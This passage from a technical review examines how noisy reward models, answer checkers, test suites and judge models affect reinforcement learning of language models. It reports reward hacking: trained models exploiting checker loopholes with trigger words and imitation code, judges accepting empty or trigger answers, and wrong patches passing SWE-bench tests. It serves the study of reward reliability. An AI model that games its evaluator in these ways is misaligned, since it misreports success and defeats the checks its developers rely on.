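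Some of the PluriHarms pairs differed in meaning, so part of the 36% is reasonable. Among pairs that differed only in wording, 16.7% of the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

In 44 cases in PRISM, a person scored exactly the same exchange more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real opinion but had to give a number anyway. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the person seemed to form a preference on the spot, depending on what came to mind. One person scored a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

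In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests an average of 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests.

This shows that the verdicts depend heavily on whose ratings the developer keeps, but not that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates every request at 100 is perfectly consistent and as severe as possible, so the scale itself could produce part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

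### Estimating errors from the labels alone

Most preference datasets contain no repeated ratings, so some researchers use an algorithm to estimate how many labels are wrong. Programs such as Cleanlab train a model to predict the labels and flag those that contradict the model's predictions. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied Cleanlab to five datasets in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*.

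| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The 39% for HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of choices between chatbot answers, is an estimate of how many labels are hard to predict. A label can be hard to predict because it is wrong, because people's tastes differ, or because the predicting model is weak. Pan and colleagues also model the score of each answer separately, whereas HH-RLHF records comparisons, so a good answer that narrowly lost to a better one may look mislabelled even though the comparison was right.

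The method can also miss errors. If a judge model always prefers the longer answer, another model can learn to predict its labels almost perfectly, and few of those labels will look suspicious. The low figure for UltraFeedback is therefore weak evidence that its labels are right.

### Answer checkers

Automatic answer checkers are easier to audit because correct answers in mathematics have known equivalents. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, applied 43 kinds of rewriting to a set of 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations. The table covers rewrites that preserve the answer's meaning.

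| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Main source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Three-stage cascade (text, number, algebra) | 87.3% | No verdict returned |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

Xin found that 93% of the failures under the LaTeX setting of Math-Verify, a software library, came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Earlier reports had attributed such failures to the complexity of LaTeX, the code that mathematicians use to typeset formulas. The library's two settings disagreed on about half of the equivalent pairs.

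The test added stray full stops more often than models do, so these percentages are not error rates on real answers. Xin also scored each checker only on the forms it is said to handle, so the four figures come from overlapping but different sets of answers. Without the 2,000 answers that Xin made up to cover rare forms, the range narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%, and the cascade slightly overtakes the string comparison.

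The cascade also made a systematic false-positive error. It accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more and rejected every one when the correct answer was smaller. The average false-positive rate over the whole test was 16%, which obscures this split.

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers when they grade answers that models actually wrote. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, at least 99% of the mathematics answers these checkers accept are correct, but they accept only 86–93% of correct answers. On general science questions, where answers are less uniform, they accept only 35–58% of correct answers.

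Another audit in the survey examined 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% of them were correct. This figure depends on how often the policy is right, and it differs from the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected. For example, if a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and all wrong ones, about 2% of its rejections are mistakes when the policy is right 20% of the time, and about 29% when the policy is right 80% of the time.

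### Test suites and proof checkers

Test suites tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because a program can pass if no test exposes its fault. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered models' measured success rates by up to 19–29%. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the larger suite had rejected the others by mistake.

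SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix faults in real software. For 28.5% of a sample of its tasks, an attacker who could keep trying found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. This figure measures how many tasks had a loophole the attacker could find, not how often ordinary wrong patches pass. It may be the more relevant measure for a learner that makes many attempts at the same task.

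Tests can reject correct solutions. When a language model wrote extra tests to close loopholes in existing ones, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Proof-checking software verifies every logical step, but it confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. If that statement mistranslates the original problem, a valid proof may solve a different one. An audit of five collections of formal problems found 4,833 suspected faults, 398 of which were confirmed by mechanical proof.

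### Judge models

Judge models more often err by accepting. The table gives rates from Gupta and Joshi's survey, together with the J that follows from them.

| Evaluator and material | False negatives | False positives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Judge model, the same mathematics problems | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Weak judge with a medical rubric | 6.8% | 10.3% | 0.83 |
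| Weak judge with a science rubric | 4.4% | 19.8% | 0.76 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

AceMath-7B-RM is an exception to the pattern, but its test used artificially corrupted wrong answers, which may be easier to reject than natural ones. The audit of the two rubric judges used a panel of stronger models as the standard, so it did not count mistakes that the panel shared with a judge. The rows are therefore better evidence of the direction of the errors than of which evaluator is best.

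An evaluator's error rate on ordinary answers is also a poor guide to its error rate on answers that trigger a weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which the "answer" was only a symbol, such as a colon, or a stock phrase that introduces reasoning. Llama-3-70B accepted these empty answers 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. Both are older models, but larger judges in the tests were not reliably safer. When other researchers searched for triggers using a judge's own likely outputs, false-positive rates exceeded 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic additions to an answer fooled judges less often, at most 58% of the time.

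### Mistakes that evaluators share

If judges erred independently, a developer could get reliable verdicts by having several of them vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested for independence using nine models from seven developers. Each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people.

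Individual judges were right 64% to 72% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same error patterns would reach about 94% by majority vote, even allowing for some items being harder than others. The actual panel reached 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best judge alone outperformed the panel.

Kohli measures the overlap with a formula from survey statistics. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

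*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same sort could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

If the nine judges' errors had been independent, all nine should have been wrong together on fewer than one of the 1,000 items. They were all wrong on 51, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong answer. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, rather than the 99.99% that independent errors would imply.

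Some of these shared errors may be legitimate disagreements with people. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the 100 annotators were divided, and a judge that sides with a large minority counts as wrong. However, on the items that all nine judges got wrong, just over half of the errors were false reports of a contradiction. This uneven spread suggests that the models share a bias.

Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimates error correlations of 0.94–0.97 within panels of Qwen3 copies. By Kohli's formula, such a panel, however large, would be equivalent to at most about 1.06 independent votes. Errors were still correlated when panels mixed models from different developers under the same instructions.

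Simple checkers can also make correlated errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question. A checker that misjudges one answer in a GRPO group is therefore likely to misjudge others, although the difficulty of the question may explain part of the correlation. A later section on remedies covers ways of combining raters that account for correlated errors.

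### Accuracy that falls as the judged system improves

An evaluator's error rates also depend on whose answers it judges. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge answers from all 15 without seeing the answer key. To compare rejection rates fairly, they used only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer.

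Most judges accepted correct answers reliably, especially when a stronger model had written them, but they also accepted more of the stronger models' mistakes. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. J cannot exceed the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, so Qwen2.5-72B's J on Qwen3-32B's answers was at most 0.17.

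Ordinary accuracy can hide this decline. Suppose the weaker model is right 40% of the time, the stronger one is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts every correct answer. As J falls from 0.68 to 0.17, the judge's accuracy rises from 81% to 83%, because the stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for it to misjudge.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the effect to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes, while a strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution looks sound. Using a better judge did not solve the problem, since GPT-4o lost much of its advantage over the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the models being judged improved.

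Judges often grade an answer by comparing it with one they worked out themselves, so they also reject correct answers to questions they cannot solve. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the study, judges rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

Zhou and colleagues compare different models, so their study does not show that a judge would similarly lose accuracy as a single model improved during training. Gupta and Joshi report signs of such a decline. In one training run with a medical rubric, the share of a weak judge's newly credited criteria that it had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%, while a stronger judge showed no such trend. In another run, the evaluator was a majority vote among the model's own answers, and the accuracy of its rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 training steps.

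The decline is not inevitable. When researchers trained a model on MBPP tests that let some wrong solutions pass, the amount of wrong code rewarded did not grow over 800 steps. A test suite runs the program, so making a wrong solution look convincing does not help it pass.

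## Training experiments with random errors

An audit measures how often an evaluator errs, but not how those errors affect a model trained on its verdicts. To measure that, researchers take a checker that is nearly always right and flip a known share of its verdicts at random. They train a language model on the altered verdicts and test it with the original checker. Four such studies from 2025 and 2026 report drops in test scores ranging from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points.

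### Why the sign of J sets the direction

Rad and colleagues derive how GRPO should behave with a noisy evaluator. For a given question, let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is bad. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, σ. The gap between the average advantages of good and bad answers is therefore *J*/σ, where *J* is the difference between their average rewards.

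To see how the gap changes *p*, let *z* be the log-odds of a bad answer, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Making a bad answer more likely raises *z* in proportion to 1 − *p*, and making a good answer more likely lowers it in proportion to *p*. Bad answers turn up with probability *p* and good ones with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected change in *z* is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*) × (average advantage of bad answers − average advantage of good answers) = −*p*(1 − *p*) · *J*/σ.

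A small change in *z* changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. With a learning rate of η, the expected change in *p* at each step is therefore

−η · (*J*/σ) · *p*²(1 − *p*)².

Every factor in this product except *J* is positive, as long as the model sometimes answers the question correctly and sometimes incorrectly. The share of bad answers therefore falls when *J* is positive, stays the same on average when *J* is 0, and grows when *J* is negative. *J* plays the same role in the drift formula for reward-inaction.

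The formula also gives the speed of learning. When half the model's answers are good, an evaluator with a J of 0.6, like the invented one in the first section, teaches about 0.6 times as fast as a perfect one. Rad and colleagues conclude that errors change how fast a model improves but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. The slowdown is greatest once nearly all answers are good. Cutting the remaining share of bad answers tenfold then multiplies the total training time by about three with a perfect evaluator, but by ten with one that sometimes rejects good answers. A model that never gets the question right (*p* = 1) learns nothing from any evaluator, because it never produces a good answer to reward.

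### Code generation at different values of J

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, using 10,239 Python problems that come with tests. They flipped verdicts at random, independently for each answer, and trained the model for two passes through the problems. They then measured the share of 594 other problems it solved on the first attempt, which was 12.8% before training. The results are averages over five runs.

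| J | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative, and the gain was roughly proportional to the size of J. With J at 0.7, the model made 73% of the gain it made with perfect verdicts. With J at 0.3, it made 40% or 23%, depending on the kind of error. Slower learning would produce this pattern if training stopped at a fixed time. The runs were too short to show whether the slower learners would have caught up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

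The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the formula predicts for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model worsened, it wrote longer answers, some of which exceeded the length limit. The training software gives these answers zero reward even if they would have reached a correct solution, which would have lowered J further.

At a J of 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with their result for the last stretch of training, but in that stretch a model learns faster from an evaluator that never rejects good answers, which is the opposite of what they observed. The σ in the formula explains the finding better. When a model is mostly wrong, an evaluator with only false negatives gives very few rewards, so σ is small and dividing by it magnifies each reward. On a question that the model gets right 13% of the time,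 σ is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so by the formula the model learns 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives. In groups of eight answers, the size used in the experiment, that advantage shrinks to about 1.25 times, because nearly three-quarters of the groups contain no rewarded answer. By the same formula, false negatives become the more harmful error once the model gets more than half its answers right, so the result may apply only to hard questions.

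### Flips per question and flips per answer

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for some questions, so that every correct answer to those questions earned 0 and every wrong one earned 1. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen-2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with a peak of 75.85% without flips. With 50% flipped, where J is 0, training collapsed.

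Llama-3.1-8B was far less tolerant of errors. Its accuracy fell to zero with 30% of questions flipped, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak reasoning, but their use of PPO may have contributed. PPO, an older relative of GRPO, compares each reward with a prediction from a second network instead of with the rewards for other answers in the group. If a weak model gets all its answers to a flipped question wrong, they all earn a reward of 1 and PPO can reinforce them all, whereas GRPO would learn nothing from the question because the rewards are equal.

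Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected that flipping single answers would only slow training, but they report no test of this. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two and found the reverse. They trained two models on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. The models wrote 16 answers per problem, and each answer's reward was the share of tests it passed. The table shows the best score on 90 other problems when 10% of verdicts were flipped in different ways.

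| What each flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every test result for all 16 answers | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for all 16 answers | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every test result for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test result for one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flips that affected single answers did more harm in both models, but the sizes of the differences are uncertain because most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs.

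The GRPO formula may explain the difference. Reversing every verdict in a group reverses every advantage, so if this happens to 10% of groups, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times its normal value. Flipping 10% of verdicts individually also multiplies the difference in average reward between good and bad answers by 0.8, but it raises σ as well. On a question with pass-or-fail rewards that the model gets right 95% of the time, σ rises from 0.22 to 0.35, and the gap in advantage between good and bad answers falls to half its normal size. If all 16 answers in a group are correct, reversing the whole group has no effect because the rewards are still equal. Individual flips give at least one of those answers a wrong verdict 81% of the time, and training then discourages a correct answer.

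Plesner and colleagues also varied the share of reversed groups. Qwen3 8B's average best score was 0.896 at 20%, 0.880 at 30%, 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%. Even the last figure is above the model's score of 0.487 before training. At 50%, the evaluator could not tell good programs from bad, but it still penalised answers without a properly marked block of code, because the experimenters never reversed this penalty.

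Real errors probably fall between these two designs. The correlation between errors on the same question would be 0 with independent flips and 1 with whole-group flips, and the 0.53 mentioned earlier, from *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), is about halfway between them. However, a real checker that misreads one notation tends to reject the correct answers along with the wrong ones. That produces a tie, which wastes the question but doesn't reverse the scores.

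### Why the reported losses differ so much

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) report the largest accuracy losses, in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. They flipped verdicts on individual answers and trained with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by σ. The table shows final accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
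| 0.8 | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 0.7 | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 0.5 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 0.3 | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

On harder mathematics problems, losses depended heavily on the model. With J at 0.3, Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2. The Llama model lost 1.8 points with fewer errors, so differences of a point or two here may be due to chance. Across all experiments, losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points.

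Part of the spread in results comes from a penalty that many developers add to keep a model close to its starting point. The penalty is a weight, β, multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved. Evaluator errors weaken the effect of the rewards but not that of the penalty, so the trained model stays closer to its starting point. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with such a penalty, a noisy evaluator lowers final accuracy however long training lasts. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own equation.

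The loss can be small. Suppose the starting model gets a question right 10% of the time, and the evaluator accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 30% of good ones. With β at 0.5, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula for GRPO gives a final accuracy of 46%, compared with nearly 100% for a perfect evaluator. With β at 0.05, the final accuracy is nearly 100% with either evaluator. The formula assumes that every round of training finds the best possible policy, so it does not show how quickly a real model would reach that accuracy. The other three studies trained without the penalty.

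The amount of training also differed. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, the models saw each problem about 33 times over about 260 steps. Which verdicts were flipped was decided anew each time, so seeing a problem again could correct the effect of an earlier wrong verdict. Rad and colleagues' model saw each problem only twice.

El Mansouri and colleagues did their main runs without clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change the probability of an answer. Without this limit, a few wrong verdicts can change the model a lot. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the result with noisy verdicts by about 6 points. El Mansouri and colleagues found that clipping makes training steadier but does not remove the bias that the errors introduce.

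None of this explains why Qwen3-4B lost so much more than Llama-3.2-3B with the same flips, benchmark and method. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that a model's tolerance of bad rewards depends on how well its existing abilities fit the task. That would help explain why Qwen does better than Llama in one study and worse in another, though the two studies also used different tasks.

### Flipped preference labels

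When people compare two answers, a random flip reverses the recorded winner. If flips occur at rate η and the better answer would normally win with probability *P* under the Bradley–Terry formula, it is recorded as the winner with probability η + (1 − 2η)*P*. This probability is above one half whenever *P* is above one half and η is below one half, so a reward model with enough data can still learn the right order.

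Random flips do distort the distances between scores. With 20% of labels flipped, a lead of one point looks like 0.57, a lead of two points like 0.99 and a lead of four points like 1.32. A far better answer therefore gets much less extra credit than it should. A developer also needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons to establish the order, the same factor that applied to Angluin and Laird's labelled examples.

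Lv and colleagues provide some evidence on how a reward model's accuracy affects training, although the errors they studied were not random flips. They trained reward models on human preferences and stopped at different points, which gave accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65%. They then used each one to train Qwen-2.5-7B and had GPT-4o compare the resulting models' answers to 200 open-ended questions. The model trained with the 85% reward model had a net lead of only 4% over the one trained with the 75% version, but 25% over the one trained with the 65% version. The least accurate reward model also scored most answers close to 0.5, which may explain part of the larger gap.

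An overall error rate also treats every label as equally important. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, tested two ways of training a model on how strong preferences are. One made the model better at predicting which answer would win, and the other made it better at writing answers. They found that doing better on weak preferences can mean doing worse on strong ones and can lower the quality of what the model writes. Flipping a label on a clear-cut pair may therefore do more damage than flipping one on a near tie.

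### Random rewards that raised scores

A reward that ignores the answer has a J of 0, so a model should learn nothing from it. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, such a reward raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. But Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which random rewards appeared to work very well. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025.

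Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which limits how much one training update can change a word's probability. If an update can raise a probability by at most a fifth of its current value, a word at 2% can rise only to 2.4%, but a word at 85% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. The effects of random rewards and penalties therefore do not quite cancel out, and training can strengthen what a model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to reason in the style of computer code, and Shao and colleagues believe training amplified this tendency.

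In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues argue for a rival explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model could not have seen, they found that only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards might therefore help a model recall answers without making it better at mathematics.

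Chen and colleagues dispute the clipping account in *Exploration vs. Exploitation*. They calculate that clipping has too small an effect to matter, report gains in models outside the Qwen family, and attribute the gains to the strength of the model. *Mirage or Method?* questions whether memory fully explains the gains, because random rewards improved results on two kinds of reasoning task where the models were already capable. The studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, so the dispute remains open.

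All three explanations imply that a higher score does not prove that the model learned from the evaluator. For example, Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using any of 40 stock phrases, such as "first I need to", without checking its answers. It peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500, before its answers grew too long to finish. Checking the answers had raised the peak by less than 6 points, so MATH-500 is a poor test of how much wrong verdicts hurt this model. The problem could be widespread, because Gupta and Joshi found that of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. A run with J at 0, like the one Rad and colleagues included, shows how much of a gain does not come from the verdicts.

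### What "errors only slow learning" requires

Random errors can slow training without making the final model worse, but only if the model sometimes answers correctly, training stays stable and lasts long enough to make up for the slower learning, and any penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak. Llama-3.1-8B's collapse shows that a positive J does not guarantee stable training.

J must also be positive on each question. Random flips ensure this by design, but a real evaluator's J can be positive on average and negative on some questions. If J is 0.8 on three-quarters of the questions and −0.4 on the rest, the average is 0.5, but training favours wrong answers on a quarter of the questions. Rad and colleagues' equation also allows J to change during training, and the model gets worse whenever J is negative. This can happen if the model learns to produce answers that the evaluator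 wrongly accepts (see the next section).

Finally, the errors must average out. Most of these experiments drew new flips each time a question came up, whereas errors in an answer key repeat. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, and they found no safe level.

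## Training experiments with errors the model can learn to trigger

Unlike the random errors in the previous section, systematic errors can become less common during training as the model learns to avoid answers the evaluator wrongly rejects, or more common as it learns to write more of the answers the evaluator wrongly accepts.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues studied this with long sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate any number of these sums and check the answers exactly, so the researchers always knew the true reward. They added one kind of error at a time to a perfect checker and used it to train two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and at each step the model answered 64 new sums four times each.

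They distinguish four outcomes. Training is ideal if the checker makes almost no errors. In a delay, accuracy lags behind ideal training but ends up about as high. In a plateau, it improves and then stalls at a lower level. In a collapse, it eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums after training.

| What the checker got wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
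| (Model before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected correct answers that used a common formatting code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
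| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and the rejected format mostly delayed learning, although when the checker rejected half of its correct answers, OLMo3-7B had not caught up by the end of training. The systematic false positives caused plateaus and collapses. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern with three random seeds, with two other versions of GRPO, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

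### Why one keyword stalled learning and another destroyed it

The two keywords affected the checker in the same way but led the models to behave very differently. Models trained with "Certainly" learned to open with the word and then work through the sum as usual. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly all of them earned the same reward, so GRPO had few reward differences to learn from.

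Some of Qwen's improvement to 64.3% may come from less random word choice rather than better arithmetic. Before training, it scored 20.6% with the sampling setting used in training, but 53.3% with a less random setting. Training often makes a model's word choice less random too. OLMo's gain is harder to explain this way, because its untrained score with the less random setting was only 28.3%.

When the checker rewarded the word "python", the models used the word and also wrote imitation computer code with a made-up output, because they couldn't run code. This method almost always gave wrong answers. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one model gave about −33.05.

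Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage. They take the model's answers before training, calculate each answer's advantage as a perfect checker would score it, and average over the answers that contain the trigger:

*C*(*t*) = (sum of the true advantages of answers containing *t*) / (number of answers containing *t*).

Suppose a model writes ten answers to a sum and two are correct. With a perfect checker the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct answer has an advantage of +2 and each wrong one −0.5. Now consider two possible triggers:

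| | Polite opening | Imitation code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers containing it | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong answers containing it | 2 | 2 |
| Initial frequency | 40% | 20% |
| Conditional advantage | (2 + 2 − 0.5 − 0.5)/4 = +0.75 | (−0.5 − 0.5)/2 = −0.5 |
| J of a checker that accepts it | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With either trigger, the checker accepts both correct answers and two of the eight wrong ones, so J is the same. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each rejected one about −0.82. If the trigger is the polite opening, training makes that opening more common, and both correct answers already use it. If the trigger is imitation code, the two answers with code average +1.22, while the eight without it average −0.31 because six of them were rejected. Training therefore moves the model away from ordinary working, the only method that produced correct answers.

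### How common the trigger is at the start

A model must produce a trigger before training can reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues tested how the trigger's initial frequency and its conditional advantage combine. They collected three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of OLMo3-7B's answers before training, and trained a separate model for each of 51 phrases, using a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the results:

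| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that went with correct answers led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with the correct working. Phrases that went with wrong answers caused a collapse only if they were common. With the last phrase in the table, the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over without giving an answer. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers faded as the model improved, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker.

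These runs used one model and a narrow range of frequencies, so they do not establish a general threshold between rare and common. Frequency also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the loophole that ruined the other two models did not harm it.

Training went better when the wrongful reward was less reliable. When "python" earned it only 80% of the time, neither model fully collapsed, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, training was close to ideal. A likely reason is that imitation code then earned only about 0.5 on average, while a model that learned to add could earn about 0.9.

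### J before training and J during training

Egashira and colleagues conclude that overall measures such as J do not predict the outcome of training, which is clearly true of J measured before training. When the trigger phrase was "reason step by", which initially appeared in about one answer in eight, J began at about 0.85 or higher, but accuracy ended at 2%. OLMo3-7B still reached 87.4% with a checker that accepted a random half of wrong answers, although that checker's J was only 0.5.

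J changed during training, which partly explains the plateau. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. The checker's rule stayed the same, but by then almost all of the model's wrong answers were close enough to pass. J on the model's current answers had therefore fallen almost to 0, where Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that learning stops. The plateau fits the equation if J is updated during training, but not if J is fixed at its starting value.

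Updating J does not explain every result. Rad and colleagues' equation predicts a decline only when J is negative. The keyword checker never rejected a correct answer, so its J could not fall below 0, yet the "python" runs got worse. The equation assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted, but this checker always accepted one style of wrong answer and rejected the rest.

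In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it accepted only errors above the right answer or only errors below it. The stricter checker made fewer mistakes at first, but training with it produced worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B. The pattern of acceptance matters because a one-sided range lets the model earn reward by consistently guessing too high or too low.

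*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses how accuracy can fall even though the checker accepts every correct answer. If the checker accepts a share *p* of answers, and a share *q* of the accepted answers are wrong, the share of correct answers is *p*(1 − *q*). If *p* rises from 50% to 80% while *q* rises from 30% to 60%, the average reward rises by 30 points, but the share of correct answers falls from 35% to 32%.

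Whether *q* rises depends on how learning one kind of answer affects the others. Let **c**, **e** and **r** be the directions in which the model's adjustable numbers must move to make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. In an idealised form of training with very small, exact steps, *q* grows when

(**e** − **c**) · (**c** − **r**) + *q*|**e** − **c**|² > 0.

The second term is never negative and grows with *q*, so accepted errors are harder to remove the more common they are. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. If the first term is negative and outweighs the second, correct answers become more common relative to accepted errors.

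In a small simulated decision problem, Moya and colleagues kept the checker the same and varied the starting value of *q*. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong, accuracy improved. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

They also trained a very small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and the prompt included a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker accepts and 40% answers that it rejects. If the model reproduced this mixture, the checker's J would be 0.57. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, and only 2.2% were correct.

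Moya and colleagues prove that no one can detect such a failure from the training record alone, because the prompts, answers, verdicts and updates would be the same even if every accepted answer were correct. Detecting the errors requires separate information about correctness, which someone may be able to get just by reading the answers.

### Judge models and flawed rules in training

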